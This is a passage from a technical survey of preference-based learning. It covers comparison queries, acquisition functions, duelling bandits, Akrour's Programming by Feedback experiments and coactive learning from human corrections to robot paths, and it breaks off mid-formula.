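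Expected improvement has a weakness when the data are comparisons. The formula treats f, the favourite's utility, as known, but the system has only inferred it from noisy answers. If a chance win has inflated f, good alternatives will look less promising than they are. Brochu's 2010 thesis extended the approach to animation, but González, Dai and colleagues (2017) reported in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that its method performed poorly on their test problems. They attributed this to the method's greedy choices and badly calibrated model.

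Their own system directly models the outcome of comparing each pair of candidates. It scores a candidate by its average probability of beating a randomly drawn opponent, and recommends the one with the highest score. If a single utility function underlies the answers, this is also the candidate with the highest utility. The drawback is that the model takes two candidates as input, which doubles the number of dimensions. For recipes with five settings, the model needs ten inputs.

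To choose a pair, González and colleagues recommended a form of posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. The system draws one possible preference function at random from its posterior and takes the best candidate under it. It then pairs that candidate with the one whose probability of winning the comparison is most uncertain under the model. Early on, the draws vary widely, so the system explores. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the first candidate is usually close to the current favourite.

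They compared this method with alternatives on four mathematical functions with one or two inputs, using 200 simulated comparisons per run with logistic errors. Posterior sampling gave the best results on all four. Their version of expected improvement was so slow that they ran it on only one function, where it stayed too close to candidates it already rated highly. Choosing pairs purely to reduce uncertainty worked reasonably well but did worse with two inputs than with one. The tests were small, and the simulated expert followed the same kind of error curve that the model assumed.

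A simpler form of posterior sampling draws two utility functions and shows the best candidate under each. With the four blends, it would never show d, because none of the three functions ranks d first. But a third of the time both draws would give the same blend, and the question would be wasted. Akrour noted that this form suits robots, since finding the best policy for a sampled reward is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A system can also keep one policy from the previous round, so that it solves only one such problem between questions, though even that can be slow with deep neural networks.

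Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used posterior sampling with people wearing a powered lower-body exoskeleton. The wearers compared gaits by how they felt, so the system optimised comfort rather than a measurement such as energy use. In a follow-up study with six able-bodied wearers, the system adjusted six features of the gait, including step length and duration. It searched along one line through the space of gaits at a time, because considering every combination would have taken too long. Nobody could check the wearers' answers against a correct gait, and a preference formed in one session may change as the wearer gets used to the machine.

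### Expected utility of the best option

A more recent acquisition function, EUBO, applies the reasoning behind EUS to continuous candidates. For a pair x and y, it is the average utility of whichever is better:

EUBO(x, y) = E[max(U(x), U(y))].

This is the EUS of the pair for an expert who makes no errors. With a Gaussian process, it simplifies to the estimated utility of y plus the expected improvement of x over y, where s is now the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. Unlike ordinary expected improvement, it accounts for uncertainty about both candidates, and neither has to be the current favourite.

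*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) used such queries for designs with several measured outcomes, which the expert judges. A material can be too stiff or too flexible, so more of an outcome is not always better. Comparisons can reveal this without anyone specifying the ideal stiffness.

In *qEUBO*, Astudillo and colleagues (2023) extended the rule to queries with any number q of candidates. They proved that, under certain conditions, the gap in utility between the recommended candidate and the best one shrinks to zero faster than 1/n after n queries. They also constructed a case in which the corresponding version of expected improvement never closes the gap. These long-run results give little indication of how a rule will perform in a session of 30 answers, but the counterexample shows that more answers will not always make up for a poor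 rule for choosing questions.

### Informative questions and easy ones

Some systems choose questions to learn as much as possible about the utility function. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes an early method that recomputed the model for each possible answer and chose the query that would reduce its uncertainty most on average. The standard measure is information gain:

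information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | U)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the system cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the expert would be unsure even if her utility function were known, so subtracting it favours questions she can answer easily.

The four blends show why the second term matters. When the taster compares a and b, the system gives each answer a probability of 50%, the most uncertain prediction possible. But under the third function both blends score zero and the taster can only guess, so the question provides 0.67 bits of information. When the taster compares a and c, the answer is easier to predict, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, but the question provides 0.92 bits because the taster has a clear preference under every function.

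Bıyık and colleagues (2019) made this case for robot learning in *Asking Easy Questions*. A system that considered only how unpredictable the answer was could ask a person to choose between two identical clips. González and colleagues avoided this problem with an exploration rule that looked for pairs where the model was uncertain about the probability of winning and ignored uncertainty about the result itself. If two candidates are equally good, the result stays at 50-50 however often the expert compares them, but the uncertainty about the probability shrinks with each answer.

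A question can still have high information gain without helping the system choose a better blend. Suppose the system already knows that the taster likes c best, but not whether she prefers a burnt blend to a sour one. Asking her would provide up to one bit but would not improve her coffee. Even a useful question can be unpleasant to answer. Comparing a with d provides the same 0.92 bits as comparing a with c, but the blend she chooses is worth 1.67 less on average.

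Akrour made a similar criticism of the 2017 system that learned from short clips. That system trained three reward models and showed people the clips on which the models disagreed most. He considered this too exploratory, because the aim is not to predict every behaviour equally well. He cited 2024 research in which Hu and colleagues drew questions at random from the robot's most recent behaviour, and performance improved even though this method ignored uncertainty. However, recent runs may be too similar for people to compare easily.

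A system can also combine the two aims. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) used a score that adds expected improvement to information gain, with a weight that sets their balance. Someone has to choose that weight, and the best value is likely to depend on whether the expert gives ten answers in a session or a hundred.

### When every candidate shown has a cost

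So far, showing the expert a bad candidate has done no harm if she could choose a better one. But when a search engine tests two ways of ranking results on its users, each bad ranking makes somebody's search worse. Yue and Joachims (2009) studied this problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In a duelling bandit problem, the system picks two options each round and observes only which one wins.

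The aim is to keep the total regret low. Regret is the utility lost, summed over rounds, by showing something other than the best candidate. Because the system never observes utilities, Yue and Joachims measured the loss with probabilities. If x* is the best option and the system shows x and y, the regret for that round is

[P(x* beats x) − ½] + [P(x* beats y) − ½].

The regret is zero only if both options are as good as x*. But the system learns nothing from comparing the best option with itself, so learning requires some regret.

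The four blends illustrate this if the taster has to finish both cups. Serving c in both cups gives her 5.33 less utility per round, on average, than serving her favourite blend twice. Serving a and c gives her 9 less, but the system can then serve the blend she chose in both cups, which reduces the average loss to 2.67 per round. By the third round, the total loss is smaller than if the system had served only c. If she wants only two rounds, the system should serve c in both cups each time. The trade-off between exploration and exploitation therefore returns when the expert has to use everything she is shown.

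Many bandit methods treat the options as unrelated, which makes them slow when there are many similar candidates. González and colleagues ran one such method, Sparring, on a grid of about 900 points. It had to try every point before it began to improve and needed thousands of comparisons to approach its final result, while their own method used 200. Bandit methods are better suited to a website with a few designs and millions of visitors than to one person choosing among countless blends.

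### Climbing by comparison

Yue and Joachims also proposed a method for options that vary continuously. The system compares its current setting with another a short distance away in a random direction, and moves towards the new setting if that setting wins. Under their assumptions, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average per round falls towards zero.

The similar method of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, also moves when the changed version loses, but in the opposite direction. Given a setting x with d parameters, it picks a random direction u of length 1 and compares x with x + δu. It then estimates the gradient, the direction in which the cost rises fastest, as

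g = (d/δ) × s × u,

where s is +1 if the changed version seems worse and −1 if it seems better. The new setting is x − ηg, where η controls the size of the step. A narrow win moves the setting as far as a decisive one, because the answer does not reveal the margin. But directions that lead steeply uphill or downhill produce more consistent answers, so over many rounds the steps tend to add up in a useful direction.

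Their proof assumes that the cost is smooth, with curvature no greater than a constant L, and that random variation in the cost and its gradient is limited. It allows the cost to have more than one valley, which is an advantage for human preferences. However, it shows only that the average size of the gradient becomes small, and the gradient can be small at a mediocre setting as well as at the best one.

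The stated result is also somewhat too strong. Wang and colleagues kept δ constant and reported that, without noise, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But the last inequality in their proof contains a term proportional to Lδ, which does not shrink as T grows. Even with perfect answers, the proof therefore guarantees only that the method gets near a flat point. A smaller δ would reduce this term but increase one of the noise terms, 4σ_f/δ, where σ_f measures the noise in the cost.

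Wang and colleagues simulated a controller with a single adjustable parameter, which started no more than 1 away from its best value. In ten trials at each of two noise levels, the method converged about as fast as one that used the costs directly. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because a single parameter can only move up or down. With 50 parameters, most random directions would be nearly unrelated to the best one, and a person would have to answer many more questions. Methods of this kind seem most useful where answers are plentiful, as with clicks on a website.

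### Starting with simulated users

All these methods begin a session with little information about the user, so the first candidates are close to random. Data from earlier users can help, but Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) noted in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* that existing methods needed data from at least ten people, and new data whenever the task changed. They trained their system on simulated users instead.

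The method was tested on a keyboard that floats in front of the user in virtual reality. The simulated users followed established models of behaviour, such as Fitts' law, which uses a target's distance and size to predict how long a person takes to reach it. Varying the models' parameters produced users with different speeds and error rates. A neural network trained on these users learned which keyboard settings to try next, in effect replacing the hand-written acquisition function. The system also estimates how much a real user differs from the simulated ones and relies more on a standard acquisition function when the difference is large.

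Liao and colleagues reported that, in a study with real users, this system needed significantly fewer rounds to personalise the keyboard than standard Bayesian optimisation and also outperformed setting the keyboard by hand. The study focused on how well people typed, which Fitts' law can help to predict. No comparable law predicts whether someone will like a coffee or find a gait comfortable, so a designer would have to invent the simulated tastes or collect them from earlier users. A person with unusual preferences could then get worse suggestions at the start than from a system with no prior experience.

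## Programming by Feedback: the algorithm and its results

A system that programs a robot from comparisons has to search among programs, while the expert judges only behaviour. Between 2011 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues built a series of such systems, each making fewer assumptions about the expert than the one before. Programming by Feedback was the last and took most of its components from the earlier systems.

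### Three earlier systems

The 2011 system, preference-based policy learning, was for swarms of small robots. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and manufacturing tolerances make the robots slightly different, so each robot had to learn from its own runs. The system sorted each robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. A ranking program weighted the clusters so that the runs the expert preferred got higher weighted totals.

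Learning preferences from a description of the robot's behaviour worked much better than learning them directly from the controller's parameters, which was inefficient. Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, reported that a robot got out of a maze after 39 answers when the method used the description of behaviour.

The method had no good way to explore, because a cluster that no run had visited had a weight of zero and a robot gained nothing by discovering it. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for policies that visited different clusters from earlier ones, and adjusted the bonus after each success or failure. The bonus encouraged variety whether or not the expert was likely to like the result.

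APRIL, the 2012 system, replaced the bonus with an approximation to EUS, the average utility of whichever demonstration the expert would choose. For each new run, it trained the ranking program twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if she had preferred the best run so far. It then added together the utility each ranking gave to its preferred run, with more weight on the ranking that was easier to reconcile with her earlier answers. Unvisited clusters could now count in a run's favour, because the expert might like them.

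Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL with simulated experts on two standard problems, running each 101 times. One was driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other was choosing cancer drug doses over twelve months, where the simulated expert preferred the treatment with the lowest final sum of tumour size and toxicity. In both, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a good demonstration.

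Sebag concluded that demonstrating the behaviour is worth about 15 bits of feedback. This estimate comes from two small problems in which the demonstration was the best of 1,000 trajectories. Unlike people who watch real robots, the simulated expert made no mistakes. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reported that they could not ignore such errors once they tried APRIL on a robot.

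In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag therefore added a response model and a full posterior over utility functions, and called the result Interactive Bayesian Policy Search. They tested it on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot that had to find another robot by its lights. They acted as the experts themselves, answering "better" or "worse" by triggering the robot's front or back sensors. After five answers, all five runs had produced a policy that reached the goal. In one run, a mistaken third answer gave the highest weight to the state in which the camera saw nothing. The robot went astray but recovered one round later.

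Programming by Feedback kept the response model and the posterior. It extended the method to programs with continuous parameters, such as neural network weights, and presented it as a general way of programming.

### One round of the algorithm

The system searches among programs x but learns preferences about demonstrations y = Φ(x). It describes each demonstration by a list of numbers, such as the time the robot spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The utility function is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights form a vector w of length 1, which fixes the scale of utility. Before the expert's first answer, the system treats every direction of w as equally likely.

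A weighted sum is a crude model of the expert's preferences, but it makes the search much easier. If y₁ is the time spent in state 1, w₁ acts as a reward for being there. The system therefore infers the rewards that the designer would otherwise have had to write, and it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best program for any given w.

In each round, the expert compares a new demonstration with the best one so far. The system then updates its posterior over w and searches for the next program to show. When she stops, the system returns the program with the highest expected utility under the posterior. This may differ from the program that produced her favourite demonstration, which helps if she chose that favourite by mistake.

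Because the expert compares each demonstration with her memory of the best one, she has only one new run to watch per round. However, this limits the choice of queries. Suppose that, in the example with four coffee blends, the taster's favourite so far is d, which is worth 5 under all three utility functions. The best blend to show next is c, which gives an EUS of 7. She will certainly prefer c, so the system learns nothing. If it could choose both blends freely, it would show a and c, with an EUS of 8.33. Here the limit delays that comparison by only one round, because c becomes the new favourite and the system can show a next.

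Akrour and colleagues defended the shortcut with a result from Viappiani and Boutilier. If the system starts with the demonstration that has the highest expected utility and adds the best partner for it, the pair is worth at least 75% of the best possible query when the expert makes no errors. The favourite so far usually has a high expected utility, but blend d shows that it does not always have the highest. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply, and in their 2014 paper Akrour and colleagues left the size of the loss to later work.

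### Ridge noise

The response model assumes that the expert never errs when the preference margin z is larger than a threshold δ. Within the threshold, her chance of error falls in a straight line from one half to zero:

P(she prefers a) = ½ + z/(2δ), for z between −δ and δ.

If δ is 0.4, the expert errs 50% of the time at a margin of 0, 25% of the time at 0.2 and never at 0.4 or above.

Nobody knows δ, so the system treats it as equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum M, which the designer sets. Averaging the formula over these values gives

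P(she prefers a) = ½ + (z/2M) × (1 + ln(M/|z|)), for margins up to M.

The system uses this average to update its posterior. The table compares it with a fixed threshold at M.

| Margin, as a share of M | Chance of error if δ = M | Chance of error averaged over δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7.7% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

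M is easy to interpret, which is an advantage over the logistic and probit models. It is the smallest difference in utility that the model assumes the expert can never get wrong. But if she does make a mistake on a difference larger than M, the true utility function gets a probability of zero, and no later answers can restore it.

Akrour and colleagues let δ take a different value for each answer, which keeps a single mistake from weakening the evidence from all the expert's other answers. Suppose that M is 1 and the expert makes one mistake at a margin of 0.8. If δ were the same throughout the session, the true utility function would remain possible only with a δ above 0.8. A correct answer at a margin of 0.3 would then have a probability of at most 0.69, so it would favour the right order by at most 2.2 to 1. With a separate δ for each answer, the probability is 0.83 and the odds are 4.9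 to 1.

They added that the task or the expert's preferences may change, or that several people may take turns answering. A varying δ only partly helps, because the model still assumes a single w and so treats an answer that reflects a new preference as an error.

Varying δ also prevents the system from learning how reliable the expert is. Its estimate of her reliability depends entirely on M, which the designer chose, so after fifty correct answers it still assigns her a 20% chance of error at a margin of a quarter of M. A single δ would have let the system detect that an expert is careful and learn faster from her.

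### Finding the next program

When choosing what to show, the system calculates EUS as if the expert made no errors, because this is much easier. It still allows for errors when it updates the posterior. Akrour and colleagues proved that the loss from this simplification is small.

For any one utility function, an error by the expert loses the margin z between the two demonstrations, so the average loss is z times the chance of error. As with logistic errors, this loss is greatest at a moderate margin. Here that margin is about 0.28M, where the expert errs 18% of the time and the average loss is about M/19.6 (5% of M). Averaging over utility functions cannot raise this maximum. If the response model is right, the best query for an error-free expert is therefore within M/19.6 of the best query for the real expert.

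In the e-puck experiment M was 0.5, so the loss was at most 0.025 on a scale where two demonstrations could differ by up to 1.41. The bound covers only this shortcut, not the loss from always comparing with the favourite so far or from failing to find the best program.

Chance also affects each run of a program. Averaging EUS over many possible runs would be slow, so the system calculates it once for the average run. The result can be lower than the true EUS but never higher. Suppose the favourite is worth 5 and a new program's runs are worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The average run is worth 5, so the system calculates an EUS of 5, which is no improvement on the favourite. But the expert would choose the new run when it was worth 10 and keep the favourite otherwise, so the true EUS is 7.5. The lower figure may be the better guide, because the expert will have to use the program on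 its bad runs as well as its good ones.

To find a program with a high EUS, the system draws one utility function at random from the posterior and finds the best program for it. It then keeps only the utility functions under which that program's average run beats the expert's current favourite, averages them, and finds the best program for this average. It can ignore the other functions because under them the expert would keep her favourite. Repeating this step never lowers EUS, and in the 2014 experiments the search settled after fewer than ten repetitions.

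The search can stop at a poor solution, so the system restarts it from other randomly drawn utility functions and keeps the best result. In the example with four blends, where c is the favourite, a search starting from the third utility function proposes c again and stops at an EUS of 7. Starting from the first function, it finds blend a, which has an EUS of 8.33. Akrour and colleagues used ten restarts. A full run took less than a minute of computing on most tasks and ten minutes on the physical robot task.

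### Four tasks

The 2014 experiments covered three simulated tasks and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall.

| Task | Who judged | Runs | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 25 states | Simulated expert | 21 | About 30 |
| Nao, 13 states | Not stated | 5 | 10 |
| Nao, 20 states | Not stated | 5 | 24 |
| Cart-pole | Simulated expert | 48 | 2 |
| Bicycle | Simulated expert | 21 | 15 |

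In the grid world, a robot has to reach the most valuable of 25 squares. It can move in four directions or stay still, and half of its attempted moves fail. Each demonstration lasts 300 steps. The system used 1,000 random examples to learn how the robot moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

Thirty answers is a lot for such a small problem, since five perfect yes-or-no answers could single out one square in 25. Akrour and colleagues attributed this to the features, which described a demonstration by the time spent on each square. These features contain no information about which squares are close together, so the system had to learn the value of each one separately.

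The result also depended on details of the implementation. In a 2013 version of the task, Akrour and colleagues found that only 75% of 41 runs had reached the target behaviour after 60 answers. They suspected two causes: the program approximated the posterior with a fixed sample of utility functions, few of which still fitted after many answers, and the simulated expert's preferences depended on how soon the robot reached the goal but not on whether it stayed there. They then drew new samples during the session and used a simulated expert that assigned a value to every square. Because they changed both, it is unclear which mattered more.

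The Nao robot had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, from a fixed starting position. It had three possible actions, and each demonstration lasted ten actions. The version with 20 states took more than twice as many answers from the expert as the one with 13, but its target was also farther away, at least ten actions from the start rather than at least five. A demonstration in the larger version could therefore reach the target only if the robot wasted no moves, so most early demonstrations must have failed.

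This experiment shows that the loop can work on a physical robot and that someone can teach the robot a simple movement in minutes. Five runs per version are too few to show that the method is reliable. Even if all five succeeded, a method that works only 55% of the time would do the same about one time in twenty. A raised hand is also easy to program directly, so the test could not show whether feedback helps with movements that people find hard to specify. Akrour and colleagues suggested grasping a soft plastic cup as a test, which would be harder because the robot had no touch sensors.

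In the cart-pole task, the program has to push a cart to balance a pole on it. The simulated expert preferred the run that lasted longer, except when she made an error. On average, two answers from her were enough at every noise setting.

Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four possibilities, so most of the knowledge must have come from elsewhere. The system had 33,000 recorded examples of how the pole moves. The designers also described each demonstration with nine features, each measuring how much of the demonstration was close to a particular combination of angle and speed. The feature centred on the balanced position ended up with the highest weight, and because the designers had already supplied it, the expert had little left to explain.

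The bicycle task had the largest search space. The program was a 210-parameter neural network that controlled the torque on the handlebars and the rider's position. The reinforcement learning method used for the cart-pole failed, so Akrour and colleagues switched to CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that could test controllers in a simulator without asking the expert. With most controllers, the bicycle either fell over within 300 steps or stayed upright for all 30,000, so a success was easy to recognise but early failures were hard to rank.

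The figure of 15 answers is for M = 1, which the paper calls low noise, although in the grid world the same value represented the least competent expert. M is measured in units of utility, so its value is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the demonstrations are in utility. The paper states that performance declines gracefully with more noise, but its graph for the bicycle shows only M = 1.

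Across the tasks, the number of answers needed is a poor guide to how hard the behaviour is. Raising a hand took up to 24 answers and riding a bicycle took 15, probably because the features and simulator for the bicycle task left less to learn from feedback.

### The comparison with Wilson and colleagues

Akrour and colleagues compared two of these results with those of a 2012 method. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed the expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state. They assumed that she had a target policy in mind, and their system inferred that policy's parameters instead of a utility function. This lets the system draw a likely policy directly from its posterior. But processing each answer takes a lot of computation, because the system has to run many possible policies and measure how closely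 their runs resemble the two she compared.

On the cart-pole, the 2012 method needed about 15 queries and Programming by Feedback needed 2. On the bicycle, they needed about 20 and 15, although the 2012 version had only five actions and the 2014 version had a continuous range. Akrour and colleagues attributed the bicycle improvement to having about a fifth as many parameters to infer.

These counts are not directly comparable. A query in the 2012 method consisted of two short runs, while a demonstration in Programming by Feedback could last 3,000 steps on the cart-pole and 30,000 on the bicycle, so an expert who gives fewer answers may spend longer watching. The standards of success on the cart-pole also differed. The 2012 figure was for keeping the pole up for more than 1,400 steps, whereas the 2014 study measured the fraction of a 3,000-step run spent in balance.

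The two methods also relied on different prior knowledge. Wilson and colleagues needed to know which starting states were worth showing. Programming by Feedback did not need this, but it did need features that captured what the expert cared about, plus a simulator or thousands of recorded movements. The 2011 robots built their features from their own sensor readings, but by 2013 the designers were defining them by hand. For the e-puck, they defined 16 states that combined the other robot's distance and direction. The switch to hand-defined features may explain much of the fall in the number of answers between the maze and the later tasks.

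### When the system distrusts the expert

The most surprising result came from the grid world, where Akrour and colleagues varied how often the simulated expert erred and how often the system expected her to err. Each was set by its own value of M (0.25, 0.5 or 1), and the system's value was never lower than the expert's.

The expert's real competence mattered most for performance. The system learned faster with an expert at 0.25, even when it assumed she was at 1, than with an expert at 0.5 when its assumption was correct. But the system's assumption also affected how many mistakes the expert made. An expert at 0.25 made more mistakes when the system assumed 1 than when it assumed 0.25.

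This happens because errors depend on both the expert and the difference in utility between the demonstrations. Suppose her threshold varies evenly between 0 and 0.25. She is wrong 24% of the time when two demonstrations differ by 0.05 in utility, but only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.2. A system set to expect many errors from her learns little from each answer, so it keeps showing poor demonstrations that are hard to tell apart. She makes more mistakes on these, which slows learning further. If the system is set to expect fewer errors, the demonstrations improve sooner and her answers become more accurate.

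Overestimating an expert's error rate can therefore waste her time with extra questions and also lead to worse answers to them, as happened in the grid world.

The evidence for this is narrow. The published error curves include two assumptions for only the most competent of the three experts. The expert was a program that followed the same kind of response model as the system, so the experiment could not measure whether people become careless or bored when the demonstrations are poor. If they do, the effect on a real session would be larger.

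The experiment also did not test a system that trusted the expert too much. Mathematically, this seems risky, because a mistake at a margin above the assumed M permanently rules out the true utility function. In a poster on the 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues noted that every expert, including themselves, had made mistakes, and recommended trusting the expert to a limited extent. A designer would still have to guess M before the session, and the experiments provide no rule for choosing it.

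Most of the harm occurs at the start, when nearly all the demonstrations are poor. One remedy is to let the expert answer that the new run is neither better nor worse than the favourite. Programming by Feedback accepted only "better" or "worse", but Akrour and colleagues allowed this third answer in the 2013 e-puck experiments. The system recorded it as one "better" and one "worse". Under the ridge model, the two answers together have a probability of 0.25 if the runs are equally good and only 0.07 if they differ by half of M, so the posterior shifts towards utility functions that value the runs equally.

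Another remedy is to choose the first demonstrations more carefully. The 2011 system generated a set of random policies and first showed the expert the one that divided its time most evenly among many sensor and motor clusters. It then showed the policy that differed most from the first, so that the expert had a visible difference to judge.

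## Learning from corrections

An expert watching a robot carry a mug too high above a table can see how the path should change. If she can only compare runs, she has to wait until the system happens to propose a lower path. A correction lets her supply one herself, by pushing the arm down, moving a point on the planned path or pressing a button that means "lower". The designer still has to decide how much the system should infer from her correction.

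### What a push might mean

Suppose the robot plans to carry the mug 50 cm above the table and the expert pushes the arm down to 30 cm. The system can treat the corrected path as the best possible one, as better than the planned one, or only as a sign that the path should be lower.

| Correction taken as | What the system infers | Height of the next path |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible behaviour | 30 cm beats every other height | 30 cm |
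| An improvement | 30 cm beats 50 cm | Probably below 50 cm, possibly below 30 cm |
| A direction | The mug should be lower | 45 cm, if the designer set the step to 5 cm |

If the expert wanted the mug at 30 cm, a system that treats her correction as the best possible behaviour learns the right height at once, while one that learns only a direction needs three more corrections. But she may have wanted 10 cm and stopped pushing once the mug looked safer. The first system would then keep carrying it at 30 cm until she intervened again, and her next push would seem to contradict the first. Treating the correction as an improvement is right in both cases, because she prefers 30 cm to 50 cm, but the system then has to work out how much lower to go.

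### Coactive learning

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents a general method that assumes a user's correction improves on the system's proposal. In each round, the system receives a context x, such as a search query, and proposes a candidate y. The user returns a candidate ȳ that she prefers to y, though it need not be the best one. For example, if a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and she clicks on B and D, the system infers that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C.

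The method assumes that her utility function is a weighted sum of features φ(x, y) with unknown weights w*. Its learning algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and always proposes the candidate with the highest estimated utility. After a correction, it replaces its estimate w with

w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

Features with higher values in the correction than in the proposal gain weight, and those with lower values lose weight. If the user accepts the proposal unchanged, the weights stay the same.

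For the mug, suppose one feature measures how close the path stays to the table and another how upright the mug stays, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The current weights are 0.2 for closeness and 1 for uprightness. The expert's push raises closeness by 0.4 but also tilts the mug, which lowers uprightness by 0.2. Adding these changes to the current weights gives new weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The last column of the table assumes that her true weights are 1 and 1.8.

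| Path | Closeness | Uprightness | Score before | Score after | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.82 |
| Her correction | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.86 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| Very low | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.88 |

The robot next proposes the very low path, which the expert never showed it. She likes that path slightly better than her own correction, but the low path would have been better still.

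To measure how good a correction is, Shivaswamy and Joachims compared its gain with the largest gain possible. They called feedback α-informative if

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ,

where y* is the best candidate and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The term ξ is zero if the correction achieves the required gain, and otherwise makes up the shortfall. The push improved the path by 0.04 when the best path would have improved it by 0.12, so it satisfies the definition with α = 1/3 and no shortfall.

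They then proved that after T rounds the average regret per round is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT),

where ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector and R is the greatest length of any candidate's feature vector. The proof relies on the fact that the system always shows the candidate with the highest score. Under the current weights, the correction cannot score higher than the proposal, so the updates partly cancel one another and the length of w is at most 2R√T after T rounds. But each correction also adds its true gain in utility to the product of w and w*. That product cannot exceed the two lengths multiplied together, so the total gain from all the corrections is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Dividing by αT gives the first term of the bound.

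This first term halves when the number of rounds quadruples and doubles when α is halved. An expert whose corrections achieve a third of the possible gain therefore needs nine times as many rounds for the same guarantee as one who always supplies the best candidate. The other term shrinks with more rounds only if the shortfalls also shrink. If they average 0.01 and α is 1/3, the bound never falls below 0.03.

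Shivaswamy and Joachims also showed that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. In their worst case, every context involves a feature that no earlier context used, so past corrections don't help. For most tasks, the bound is much too pessimistic to predict how many corrections a person will have to make. With the four paths above and α = 1/3, the bound takes about 10,600 rounds to fall to 0.12, which is what the robot already loses by following its original plan.

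In simulations, α affected regret less than it affects the bound. Regret with α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret with α = 1, because the simulated users often gave better corrections than the definition required. The algorithm also doesn't need α as an input.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's behaviour reveals improvements, using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new order with the original. According to ratings by five assessors, the new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining lists had not changed, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. This supports the assumption for search, where assessors can agree on which pages answer a question, but not for matters of personal taste.

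### Correcting a robot's plan

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) adapted the preference perceptron to robot arms in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. They argued that the best path for an arm with many joints is hard to demonstrate, because the user has to specify the position of the whole arm at every moment, and that improving one bad point on the path is easier.

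In a longer study, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) tested the method on 16 supermarket checkout tasks with a Baxter robot and 35 household tasks with a PR2. Users could re-rank the robot's proposed paths by choosing one they preferred to its top-ranked one. They could also correct a point on the path. On Baxter, they moved the arm by hand while its motors cancelled its weight, and on PR2, they dragged the point in a simulator. The robot learned weights for combinations of object properties, such as carrying a liquid over electronics, and for 75 features of the movement.

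Jain and colleagues compared this method with three others, using paths that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of each method's top choice divided by the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Baxter, checkout | PR2, household |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follows preferences coded by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Takes each correction as the best possible path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
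| Takes each correction as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The large difference between the last two rows suggests that how a system interprets corrections matters a great deal. Users improve on their own earlier corrections, so a method that treats each one as the best possible path collects examples that contradict one another. However, the two methods also fit their weights differently, which could account for some or all of the difference.

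Five students then trained Baxter on ten tasks each and stopped when they were satisfied. On average, each task took about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. The students corrected the arm by hand more often on difficult tasks.

Afterwards, the five participants rated the results of their own training between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average. Two of them gave higher ratings to paths that other people had trained. The study shows that people can improve a robot's movements in minutes, but it's weak evidence that the robot learned each person's individual preferences.

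### Pushing a robot while it works

These users looked at a planned path before the robot carried it out. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to learn when a person pushed it during a task. Robots that work near people usually give way when pushed and then return to their plan, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people push because the plan is wrong, so a push is evidence about the weights the robot used to make the plan.

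A push happens at one moment, but the utility function scores a whole path. The robot therefore estimates the path that the person intended by bending its plan at the point of the push and spreading the change smoothly to the points before and after. If r is the planned path and h the intended one, the response model is

P(h | r, w) ∝ exp(w·Φ(h) − λ‖h − r‖²),

where Φ adds up the features along a path and λ sets the cost of effort. People are likely to choose paths that they value highly and can reach without pushing hard. A small push can therefore mean that pushing is tiring, not that the person is nearly satisfied.

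After several approximations, Bajcsy and colleagues arrived at the update

w + η [Φ(h) − Φ(r)],

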